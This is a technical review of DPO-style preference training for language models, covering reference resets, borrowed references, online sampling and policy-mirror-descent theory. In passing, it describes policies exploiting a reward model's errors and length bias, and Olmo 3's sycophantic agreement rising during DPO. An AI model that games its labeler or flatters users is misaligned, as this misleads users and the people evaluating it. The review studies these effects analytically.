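To test whether resets do more than weaken the penalty, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue data with several values of β, with and without resets, and measured each policy's KL divergence from the original SFT model. GPT-4 rated the answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low divergence, the methods scored about the same. As divergence grew, the original methods' scores began to fall, while the TR versions' scores kept rising for longer and reached a higher peak. They conclude that lowering β alone is not enough to match the TR versions.

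This is better evidence for resets than the win rates, because it compares whole curves and includes small values of β. The β/k calculation rules out such a difference under exact optimization, so if the difference is real, it must come from the optimization path or the finite data. The differences were modest, with average scores from roughly 6.3 to 7.1, and the plots used the α and τ that had already done best on this dataset.

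DPO with β = 0.01 and TR-DPO with β = 0.03 ended up at the same divergence. Both lowered the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses in the data, but TR-DPO lowered them less, so less probability went to responses outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues attribute overoptimization to probability moving to such responses. The comparison doesn't explain why resets would have this effect. At equal divergence, TR-DPO also generally produced shorter answers than DPO.

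Lowering β during training, as LSC-DPO does, can also keep the DPO gradient from vanishing while the reference stays fixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest exploring β schedules as an alternative.

### Borrowing another model as the reference

A moving reference is only one alternative to the usual choice. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a static reference keeps training stable but may limit how far the policy can adapt. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested how strongly to constrain the policy to the reference and which model to use as the reference. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback, one based on Mistral and the other on Llama 2 (Tulu 2).

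With the SFT model as the reference, lowering β improved scores up to a point, then sharply reduced them. The Mistral model scored 14.0 on AlpacaEval 2 at β = 0.1, 16.3 at 0.01 and 12.4 at 0.005. Tulu 2 did best at 0.02, with 10.5, and its output was degenerate at 0.005. The analysis of individual tokens suggests a reason for the drop. At small β, the probabilities of a few tokens had changed enormously, which a penalty on whole responses doesn't prevent. The largest change was to the marker that ends a response, which became much less likely, so the answers grew longer.

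They then replaced the reference with a stronger model while still training the same policy.

| Model in training | SFT score | Best with its own SFT model as reference | Best with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Best with Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the model in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two need to be similar, although they tested only four combinations. In both cases where it helped, the best β was 1.0, which is 50 to 100 times the best value with the SFT reference.

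That large β suggests that the stronger model serves more as a teacher than as a starting point to stay close to. The log-odds of a pair are log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and the margin is the policy's log-odds minus the reference's. At β = 1, the gradient on a pair becomes small soon after the policy's log-odds exceed the reference's, so the policy learns to separate the responses about as sharply as the stronger model does. The Mistral policy finished at 20.3, close to its reference's score of 20.6.

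### Training twice from the same start

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) get a reference of this kind without an outside model. They train once with DPO or SimPO, make the result the reference, return the policy to the SFT model, and train again on the same data. The reference therefore starts the second run further trained than the policy, whereas TR-DPO updates the reference from the current policy.

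The new reference changes which pairs matter most at the start. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) expresses a pair's weight in the DPO gradient in terms of the margin, which is the policy's log-odds minus the reference's. In ordinary DPO, this weight, σ(−β × margin), starts at 0.5 for every pair. Suppose the first run raised the log-odds of one pair by 50, left another unchanged, and lowered a third by 20. When the second run begins with β = 0.05, their weights are 0.92, 0.50 and 0.27. The second run therefore starts by giving more weight to the pairs that the first run learned and less to those it failed on, some of which may have wrong or conflicting labels.

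Pan and colleagues criticize TR-DPO on the same grounds. Frequent resets weaken the reference's restraint on the policy and make the weights on different pairs more nearly equal.

The experiments trained the base models on UltraFeedback pairs and the instruct models on their own responses. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO | Pre-DPO, reference from DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, reference from SimPO |
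|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

Pre-DPO trains twice, so Pan and colleagues also ran DPO for two passes with the original reference. This scored 11.0 on the 3-billion-parameter base model and 35.2 on its instruct version, both below Pre-DPO, so extra training alone doesn't account for the gain. They also split the dataset in half to test whether the reference must be trained on the same pairs as the policy. On one half, a reference trained on the same pairs gave 13.9, compared with 12.9 for a reference trained on the other half and 11.6 for plain DPO. On the second half, all three scores were within 0.3 points of each other.

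The calculation for repeated resets also applies here, because an exact optimum doesn't depend on where the policy starts. If the first run uses β₁ and the second β₂, the result is the policy that a single run would reach with

β = 1 / (1/β₁ + 1/β₂).

For the 3-billion-parameter base model, the best β values were 0.005 for the first run and 0.05 for the second, which combine to 0.0045. Under exact optimization, Pre-DPO should therefore have given almost the same result as plain DPO. It scored 2 points higher, which is some evidence that the order and weighting of pairs matter in practice. But 0.005 was the smallest β in the search, and plain DPO might have improved with a smaller value.

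sDPO, introduced by researchers at the Korean company Upstage in 2024, is closer to TR-DPO. It divides the preference data into parts, trains on them in turn, and uses the model from each stage as the starting point and the reference for the next. Since TR-DPO also makes a single pass through the data, its hard updates amount to nearly the same procedure with more stages and one continuous learning-rate schedule.

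### Dropping the reference, and tuning every method equally

SimPO removes the reference altogether. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and asks for a fixed lead γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens. Unlike DPO with constant resets, SimPO still has a gradient that fades, because the policy's lead accumulates over the run. Dividing by length matters too. Liu and colleagues tried the plain version, which removes π_ref from DPO and changes nothing else. It scored 12.8 on their Mistral model, against 16.3 for DPO, and its answers averaged 745 tokens instead of 359.

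These papers disagree about whether DPO or a reference-free method is better, partly because they differ in how much tuning they did. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that difference by putting eight offline losses through the same pipeline. For each loss, they searched at least six values of β and generally up to four learning rates, using about 651 GPU-days in total. The study appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and shares several authors with the TR-DPO paper.

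On Llama 3.1 8B, with the same training datasets as in the TR-DPO experiments, the best AlpacaEval 2 scores were 26.8 for DPO, 28.2 for IPO, and 27.7 and 28.3 for SimPO and ORPO, neither of which uses a reference policy. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8. Four losses that evaluate each response separately, instead of comparing the two in a pair, scored between 20.8 and 23.2. Whether a loss compares responses therefore mattered much more than whether it has a reference. On Llama 3.2 3B, all eight methods had similar scores, and on TL;DR summaries, seven of the eight had win rates above 90 percent.

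The reference did make training more robust. Losses that use a reference were generally less likely than reference-free losses to deteriorate when the learning rate was high relative to β, but their best scores were no higher. DPO and IPO also did better when the SFT stage had used only 1 to 5 percent of its usual data.

DPO's best β on the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.003 and IPO's was 0.001, much lower than the values in most of the experiments described so far. With those values and a fixed reference, the two methods nearly equaled the TR versions:

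| Method | Reference | Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, scores from the SimPO paper | Fixed | Llama 3 8B | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| TR-DPO, better of soft and hard | Moving | Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 21.3 |
| DPO, tuned | Fixed | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO, scores from the SimPO paper | Fixed | Llama 3 8B | 14.4 | 17.8 |
| TR-IPO, better of soft and hard | Moving | Llama 3 8B | 29.5 | 21.1 |
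| IPO, tuned | Fixed | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 19.1 |

The base models differ, and the later one started from a slightly higher SFT score (10.3 instead of 8.5). The learning rate may matter too. The TR runs used 10⁻⁶, which was also the best rate for tuned DPO and IPO. Both methods got worse at lower rates in the later study, so borrowed baselines trained at a lower rate would have been at a disadvantage.

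Even so, most of the nine-point gain on Llama 3 seems to come from a weaker constraint, which a smaller β can provide just as well, as the β/k calculation predicts. The Pythia curves at equal divergence remain the best evidence that resets do something more. Measuring that additional effect would require searching the same grid of β and learning rates for DPO and TR-DPO, starting from the same SFT model. The equal-tuning study did not include the TR methods.

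## Drawing new responses from the current policy

Reference resets change the point from which DPO measures the policy's movement, but the policy still trains on the same responses. PPO also replaces the responses, sampling new ones from the current policy after every few updates. DPO and IPO can do this too, as long as new responses can be labeled as fast as the policy changes.

### The training loop

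In each cycle, a copy of the policy generates two or more responses to each prompt in a batch. A labeler compares or scores them, and the trainer turns the results into pairs. The trainer then updates the policy on these pairs for one or more steps. Finally, it copies the updated weights into the sampling policy, discards the old pairs and starts again.

The labeler can be a person, a reward model, another language model acting as a judge, or a program that checks answers. People are slow, and training has to wait for them at every refresh. Reward models and AI judges are fast, but they make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. Programs are more reliable but work only for tasks with checkable answers, such as math and code.

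In early 2024, Guo, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that the current policy write responses during training and a second language model pick the better one. Two months later, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues argued in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that a model benefits from training on its own responses even when they are far from the best available. They also found that it helps to use a loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses, as DPO does.

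The three-response example shows how the loop corrects drift. Suppose training has produced the bad policy, which gives a probability of 0.92 to the unseen response, and that this response is poor. If the policy writes two new responses, there is a 15 percent chance that exactly one of them is the poor one, which the labeler can mark as rejected. In most of the other cases, both are the poor response, and comparing them provides no training signal. The chance of getting both the poor response and a different one rises to 49 percent with eight responses per prompt and 63 percent with twelve. This is one reason to sample a larger group and pair its best response with its worst.

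The same correction can preserve an output format. In the audio experiments in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, GRPO kept the required format without any KL penalty. Every response that broke the format received a reward of −1, so the policy was penalized for its own formatting errors as soon as it made them.

### Fresh responses and a moving reference

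Refreshing the responses and moving the reference are separate choices, though many experiments change both at once.

| | Reference fixed | Reference moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses fixed** | Offline DPO | TR-DPO |
| **Responses refreshed** | Ordinary online DPO | BPO |

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared offline DPO, ordinary online DPO and their own method, BPO, which uses the sampling policy as the reference and updates the two together. They argue that a trust region should surround the policy that generated the data, as in PPO.

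The experiments used Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on summaries and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Every method got about 10,000 labeled pairs per task and used β = 0.1. In the online runs, the sampling policy changed at every step. The table gives win rates against human-written text, averaged over three runs. The SFT model had win rates of 38.8% on summaries, 66.2% on helpfulness and 51.2% on harmlessness.

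| Task | Loss | Offline | Fresh responses, fixed reference | Fresh responses, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | DPO | 72.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 |
| Summaries | IPO | 68.5 | 83.7 | 88.6 |
| Summaries | SLiC | 74.0 | 82.6 | 90.1 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 82.2 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| Helpfulness | IPO | 81.6 | 94.5 | 96.3 |
| Helpfulness | SLiC | 83.6 | 90.3 | 92.5 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 77.5 | 96.9 | 97.7 |
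| Harmlessness | IPO | 90.1 | 94.5 | 96.3 |
| Harmlessness | SLiC | 90.1 | 95.0 | 96.5 |

Fresh responses and the moving reference both helped in every row. Fresh responses added more in eight of the nine rows, although win rates above 90 percent leave little room for a second improvement. The exception was DPO on summaries, where fresh responses added 5 points and the moving reference another 12. The offline IPO and SLiC results on harmlessness are identical in all three runs, so one of them is probably a copying error.

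Xu and colleagues also tested how often new labels are needed, since people can't label responses at every training step. They kept the total number of pairs constant and divided the labeling into rounds. With one extra round, halfway through training, BPO's win rate was 80.2 percent on summaries and 89.1 percent on helpfulness, compared with 72.0 and 82.2 percent for offline DPO. But the extra round also changed the reference policy, and they report no two-round run with a fixed reference, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new responses.

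### Why the moving reference helped

A moving reference also improves as the policy improves during training, which could explain the gain. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained a model with BPO until it won 91.5 percent of the comparisons on summaries, then used it as a fixed reference for a new online DPO run. The new run still did clearly worse than BPO, and the results on helpfulness were similar. Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from keeping the policy close to the model that wrote the responses.

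That explanation has a problem when the reference changes at every step. The policy and the reference are then identical when each update begins, so every margin is zero and the update moves the policy in the direction

(β/2) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

Averaged over pairs from the current policy, this equals 2β times the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. It contains no KL penalty, because the divergence between two identical policies is zero and so is its gradient. The update is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step. BPO at this setting removes the pull toward the SFT model and leaves only the learning rate to limit each update.

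The study lacks an obvious control, online DPO with the SFT model as reference and a smaller β. A weaker penalty may not fully explain BPO's advantage, though. When the reference itself wins 91.5 percent of comparisons, the best policy under the RLHF objective should score at least about as well, so the penalty can't be what kept that run below BPO. Training must have stopped well short of the optimum, and the fixed reference may have slowed it in some way the experiment doesn't reveal.

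The lack of restraint fits the instability that Xu and colleagues encountered. They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. With a single adapter, BPO deteriorated early in training. Using a moving average of the policy as the reference didn't fix this, but training five adapters and merging them did. More adapters also improved ordinary online DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues describe BPO's reference as the whole ensemble. If so, each adapter differs slightly from the reference, which would restore a weak restraint. Nobody seems to have tested whether this stabilized training.

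The study's largest weakness is that the reward model that labeled the training pairs also decided the win rates. A policy with no KL penalty can exploit that model's mistakes, which would raise its measured win rate. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate models for training and evaluation. The BPO results show that a moving reference helped the policy improve faster by the reward model's measure, but they don't establish that people would prefer its answers.

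### How often to refresh

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the interval between refreshes and used other models to judge open-ended answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on math problems and on requests people sent to ChatGPT. For math, a program checked the answers, and each pair contained a correct response and an incorrect one. For the other requests, a public reward model scored the responses, and each pair contained the best and the worst.

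The table gives percentages. NuminaMath refers to held-out problems from the math training collection. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates judged by a version of GPT-4, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
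| DPO, refresh every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refresh every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In math, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' shuffling test, in which somewhat stale responses did little harm. For open-ended requests, refreshing every 10 steps gave nearly the full gain on AlpacaEval 2 but less than half of it on Arena-Hard.

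The open-ended runs are the better test of fresh responses, because they all kept the reference fixed at the starting model and used the same β and learning rate. The offline responses also came from the starting model, so the gap between online and offline training can't be due to pairs written by unrelated models. In math, the online and semi-online runs updated the reference along with the sampling policy, while the offline run kept it fixed. The five-point gain on Math500 therefore combines the effects of fresh responses and a moving reference.

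Lanchantin and colleagues made only one update per batch when training with GRPO, so the clip had no effect. GRPO still matched online DPO in math and beat it on Arena-Hard.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative's report on its open Apertus models, describes DPO runs that were meant to be online but, because of a software error, drew every response from the policy at the start of the run. The runs started from an intermediate SFT model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 51.7 on 16 benchmarks. The best of them raised the average to 56.1, while offline DPO on responses from other models raised it to 55.4. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, the SFT model scored 71.7, offline DPO scored 72.6, and DPO on the model's own initial responses scored 77.8.

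The developers later fixed the error. In a separate comparison, online DPO averaged 54.6 and offline DPO 54.0, a lead about as small as that of the faulty runs. This suggests that much of the benefit at Apertus came from training on the model's own responses and relatively little from refreshing them. But the two comparisons used different checkpoints and benchmarks, and the offline runs also used a different judge and a length-normalized loss.

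Lanchantin and colleagues found that drawing new responses helped far more than it did for Apertus. The number of prompts may explain part of the difference. Their open-ended runs used only 1,000 prompts and went through them almost 50 times, so the policy had many chances to move away from the starting model's responses. Apertus was trained in a single pass through about 243,000 prompts.

### Collapse during online training

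Training on fresh responses creates a feedback loop, because what a policy learns from one batch changes the next. In the math runs, the starting model's shorter responses were correct more often than its longer ones. Preferred responses therefore tended to be short, and in some online runs the responses became so short that accuracy fell. This was more likely with a fixed reference or faster training. When the reference moved with the sampling policy, training was more stable and responses gradually grew longer. Lanchantin and colleagues don't explain why training was less stable with a fixed reference, which one would expect to hold the policy closer to its original behavior.

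Even when length remained stable, the responses became less varied. The researchers measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it always chooses the same one. In math training, entropy fell sharply in every online and semi-online run, with both DPO and GRPO. It appeared stable in offline DPO, but the researchers measured it there on responses from the starting model, which could have hidden a decline. Adding a reward for higher entropy didn't reliably prevent the collapse. Entropy fell less in open-ended training.

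If the model's responses lose variety, the training loop can eventually run out of signal. When a model solves a problem half the time, a group of eight attempts will almost certainly include both a correct and an incorrect one. When it solves the problem 99 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of groups will. The trainer has to skip the rest because it cannot form a pair of correct and incorrect responses from them. This is harmless if the model has mastered the problem, but the trainer also has to skip groups in which every response is wrong.

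Refreshing the sampling policy only every 100 steps made training on open-ended requests too unstable to use. With 1,000 prompts and a batch size of 32, that interval is about three passes through the data. Math training worked at the same interval, but with a larger β (0.1 instead of 0.01), a moving reference, different gradient clipping and a different setting in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant. If the constant is too small, even nearly zero gradients produce full-sized steps, which are mostly noise. Lanchantin and colleagues found that increasing the constant reduced sudden divergence.

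A familiar problem with offline DPO is that it often lowers the probabilities of preferred responses considerably. These probabilities fell little during the online and semi-online math runs, so adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses gave no benefit.

### Exploiting the labeler

The reward model in the open-ended experiments gave higher scores to long answers, and online and semi-online training made responses longer. Lanchantin and colleagues compensated by dividing reward by length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. This adjustment doesn't stop the policy from learning to write longer answers during training.

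Optimizing a single kind of reward also damaged other abilities. Online training on open-ended requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both math and open-ended requests gave a Math500 score of 57.3, almost as high as training on math alone, and a slightly higher AlpacaEval 2 score than open-ended training alone. New responses corrected only the faults that the labeler could detect, so a reward model for general helpfulness did little to protect mathematical accuracy.

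Some labeling rules target specific failures. When Mistral AI trained its small open models with online DPO, it automatically labeled any response that fell into an endless loop as the rejected one (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026, *Ministral 3*). A fixed dataset from other models might contain no such loops, in which case it would not teach the policy to avoid them.

Mistral also changed the labels. Its reward model estimates the probability p that one response beats another, and the loss uses both possible orders:

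−p log σ(β × margin) − (1 − p) log σ(−β × margin).

This loss is lowest when σ(β × margin) = p. With β = 0.1, a 55 percent preference gives a target margin of 2, and a 90 percent preference gives 22. Soft labels give DPO a finite target without changing the reference or adding a clip. The method needs accurate probabilities, so Mistral adjusted its reward model to calibrate them. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of weighting for a model that handles images and text. Neither report isolates the effect of this weighting.

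### The cost of fresh labels

Online training requires generating and labeling responses throughout the run. For the final 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, the policy generated 12 responses to each of about 243,000 prompts, or 2.9 million in total. The run used 24 computing nodes, 8 of them only for judging. The 70-billion-parameter model generated 8 responses per prompt and used 144 nodes, 16 of them for judging. Both runs finished in under 12 hours. To save time, the developers used a much smaller judge than for their offline data and scored only helpfulness, after finding that scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following were strongly correlated.

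Offline data don't necessarily take less work to produce than online data. For its offline pairs, the Apertus team had 24 models answer every prompt and scored about 6.2 million responses on all four criteria. But that work has to be done only once, and the team released the results for others to use, whereas online responses lose much of their value once the policy has changed. The model that scored the offline responses was also one of the 24 that wrote them, and it supplied 22 percent of the preferred responses. The Apertus report acknowledges that it may have favored its own answers.

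Semi-online training can reduce the delay. If the sampling policy changes every 10 steps, it can generate responses for all 10 batches in parallel while the main model trains. DPO also trains on only two responses per prompt, which takes less memory than training on GRPO's whole group.

Generating responses is much more expensive when the model uses outside services. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer difficult questions by searching the web. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They chose a single round of offline DPO instead. Their SFT model wrote several responses to each task, and a language model scored them. Pairing the two best responses to each task with the two worst gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering.

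This round raised the SFT model's scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. A model of similar size trained with online reinforcement learning scored higher on three and lower on the other three. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Zhou and colleagues put the search fees for their own training at zero, although their model must have used the web to write its candidate responses.

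### Recipes for recent open models

Three of the four general-purpose open model families in the table use online DPO. The fourth, Olmo 3, uses a single offline preference round followed by online reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training after SFT | Responses in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Offline DPO, then reinforcement learning | Fixed, many from other models |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | Online DPO | Current policy |
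| Ministral 3 Reasoning | GRPO, then online DPO | Current policy |
| Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium | Includes online DPO | Current policy |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | Current policy |
| Apertus 1.5, 70B | Reinforcement learning, offline DPO, then online DPO | Fixed, then current policy |

None of these recipes uses several long rounds of iterative DPO, though researchers still use it as a baseline. For example, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares offline methods with three rounds of iterative DPO.

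In Olmo 3, offline DPO prepares the model for reinforcement learning. The developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter SFT model and on the same model after DPO, and starting after DPO gave the better overall result. Fine-tuning the SFT model on only the preferred responses made it worse on every test, so the contrast with the rejected responses was essential.

Training on new responses later did not undo every effect of the fixed pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and remained high through reinforcement learning. The pairs written by two Qwen models contributed more to the increase than the pairs chosen by a GPT judge. The sycophancy may have persisted because reinforcement learning on math or code doesn't directly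 reward disagreeing with a mistaken user.

*Ministral 3* reports that online DPO improved alignment with human preferences significantly more than SFT or offline training, but gives no figures for the offline comparison. Applying online DPO to the reasoning models after GRPO substantially improved chat benchmark scores at 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations.

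Apertus gives the most detailed published comparison. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on IFEval and on Multi-IF, a similar test with several turns of conversation.

| Training | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| SFT, then online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

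Online DPO nearly matched reinforcement learning on these tests, even though its judge scored only general helpfulness, while the reinforcement learning used programs that directly checked whether the instructions were followed. The offline result is harder to interpret because those runs used responses from other models, a different judge and a different loss.

When the developers applied the same settings to a larger model, the previous 70-billion-parameter Apertus, average response length fell from 280 to 160 tokens and the coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. Lowering the learning rate and raising β from 0.1 to 0.25 or 0.35 prevented most of the damage. A KL penalty was therefore still useful with fresh responses, although the developers changed the learning rate at the same time.

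The new 70-billion-parameter model had a related problem, because reinforcement learning had shortened its responses to 253 tokens. Online DPO alone left them at 231 tokens, while offline DPO lengthened them to 501. In online DPO, the judge could choose only among the policy's own short answers, whereas the offline pairs included longer answers from other models. However, offline DPO left the share of degenerate outputs at 10.6 percent, while online DPO cut it to 2.2 percent. The developers therefore ran offline DPO first and then online DPO. The final model's responses averaged 495 tokens, and 3.3 percent of them were degenerate.

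## What theory says about repeated reference resets

Under exact optimization, repeated resets are equivalent to a smaller β, so any further benefit depends on the path training takes. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* studies this path for online training. It proves that a basic method can almost stop producing the best responses on the way to a better policy, and that regular reference resets can prevent this.

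The paper describes a policy by its response coverage:

C(π) = the average over prompts x of 1 / π(optimal responses to x).

For a single prompt, response coverage C is the average number of samples needed to see an optimal response, so lower is better. A starting model that gives an optimal response one time in six has C = 6, and the best of 20 samples from it is optimal 97 percent of the time. Response coverage is a property of a policy and changes during training, unlike the dataset coverage in the theorems about DPO. The paper calls a training algorithm coverage-preserving if the samples and gradient steps it needs grow at most polynomially with C_base, the starting model's C, and with the accuracy required.

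### How the best response disappears

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO. It samples responses from the current policy and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. If every response has its own adjustable score, an exact gradient step changes the score of response y by

α π(y) (r(y) − J),

where α is the learning rate and J is the policy's current average reward. A response that the policy rarely produces gets a small update, even if it is the best one.

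In the paper's demonstration, response A has a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 1/16, while B has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 1/3. Another 100 responses have a reward of 0 and share the remaining 60 percent. With α = 1, the first step raises A's score by 0.042 and B's by 0.157. Each zero-reward response is so rare that its score hardly falls, so part of the probability B gains comes from A. A's probability drops from 6.25 to 6.16 percent, although the average reward rises from 0.33 to 0.36. As A gets rarer, its updates shrink further, and the average reward then plateaus for a long time until A recovers.

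The paper calls this coverage collapse, and its theorem uses a more extreme case. The best response starts with probability 1/6, and the second-best, whose reward is only 3ε lower, starts with probability 1/3. To get within ε of the highest possible reward and stay there, REINFORCE must first pass through a policy whose C is roughly exp(1/(4√ε)). At ε = 0.0001, the best response's probability falls below one in ten billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps at α = 0.2, the highest learning rate the theorem covers. The gradients are exact and the responses share no parameters, so neither sampling noise nor interference between examples causes the collapse.

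This is a worst case, and even then a policy stuck on the second-best response loses only 3ε in reward. At ε = 0.001, the theorem guarantees a delay of only about 680 steps. Collapse on a single prompt also requires graded rewards. If a program scores answers only as right or wrong, the average reward equals the probability of an optimal response, so the two can't move in opposite directions. Reward models give graded scores, so the result is more relevant to preference training than to math with an answer checker.

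### Weak and strong penalties toward a fixed reference

A KL penalty toward the starting model has no gradient at the start, because the two policies are identical. It begins to favor A only after A's probability has fallen. For the demonstration to reach an average reward of about 0.99, β can't be much above 0.042. If A then became 100 times less likely relative to B than it was at the start, the penalty would favor A over B by 0.042 × ln 100 = 0.19, about as much as the reward difference does. But the update to A's score would still be multiplied by A's probability, which would be very small by then.

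A strong penalty would keep A from disappearing, but it would also prevent most of the improvement. With β = 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective gives A a probability of only 0.11 and has an average reward of 0.50.

### Approximate policy mirror descent

The paper's remedy, approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), keeps the penalty strong and moves the reference. With η = 1/β, each round works as follows:

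1. Make the current policy π_t the reference.
2. Take as the target the policy proportional to π_t(y|x) exp(η r(x,y)).
3. Train the policy toward this target for a number of gradient steps, and call the result π_{t+1}.

The table shows the demonstration with η = 1, if every round reached its target exactly. C stands for all the worthless responses together.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Average reward | Samples to see A |
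|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.1 |

Before rescaling, each round multiplies A's probability by 2.72 and B's by 2.23, however rare they are. A's probability therefore rises from the first round onward. B's rises at first, at the expense of the worthless responses, and later falls as A's keeps rising.

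The last row is also the optimum for a fixed reference with β = 1/20, so the resets keep the same optimum but make it easier to reach. When η = 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, each response's target probability is within a factor of 2.72 of its current one, so A has little room to collapse along the way. In the paper's runs, REINFORCE with a weak fixed penalty took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. APMD took 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps, and 520 with a reset every 10.

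If every round reaches its target exactly, the gap to the highest possible reward after T rounds is at most

log(C_base) / (ηT).

In the demonstration, this bound is 0.28 after ten rounds, and the actual gap is 0.08. The bound depends on the logarithm of C_base, so a model that produces the best answer once in a million samples needs only five times as many rounds as one that produces it once in 16.

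Real training misses its targets, and the errors could accumulate. The main theorem therefore requires that in every round

KL(π_{t+1} ‖ target) ≤ 1 / (64 C_base T² log(eT)).

The final gap is then at most log(2C_base)/(ηT), and on most prompts every policy in the run gives optimal responses at least half as often as the starting model does. Reaching a gap of 0.1 with C_base = 16 and η = 1 takes 35 rounds, each with a divergence from its target of at most about 0.0000002. In this example, "most prompts" means at least 77 percent. Ordinary training is far less precise, and the paper notes that many recipes take only one to four gradient steps per round.

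Resetting the reference after every step, as BPO did, removes the protection against collapse. The update is then plain REINFORCE, to which the collapse theorem applies, so this theory can't explain BPO's gains unless BPO's several adapters kept the policy different from the reference.

### What clipping contributes

The paper analyzes PPO with and without clipping. Both versions penalize divergence from π_t in each round. For the simple policies in the main proofs, the penalty alone keeps the importance ratios bounded, and the method preserves coverage without clipping.

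For more complex policies, the ratios might become very large. Clipping then limits how much one sampled response can add to the estimated objective, so the number of samples required depends on the chosen range and not on the largest ratio. This means fewer old samples are needed, but it doesn't make the optimization easier. The proof assumes that each round gets close to the maximum of the clipped objective, and the corners that clipping adds could make that maximum harder to find. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clip hardly mattered in RLHF, which is consistent with this analysis because their ratios rarely left the clipping range.

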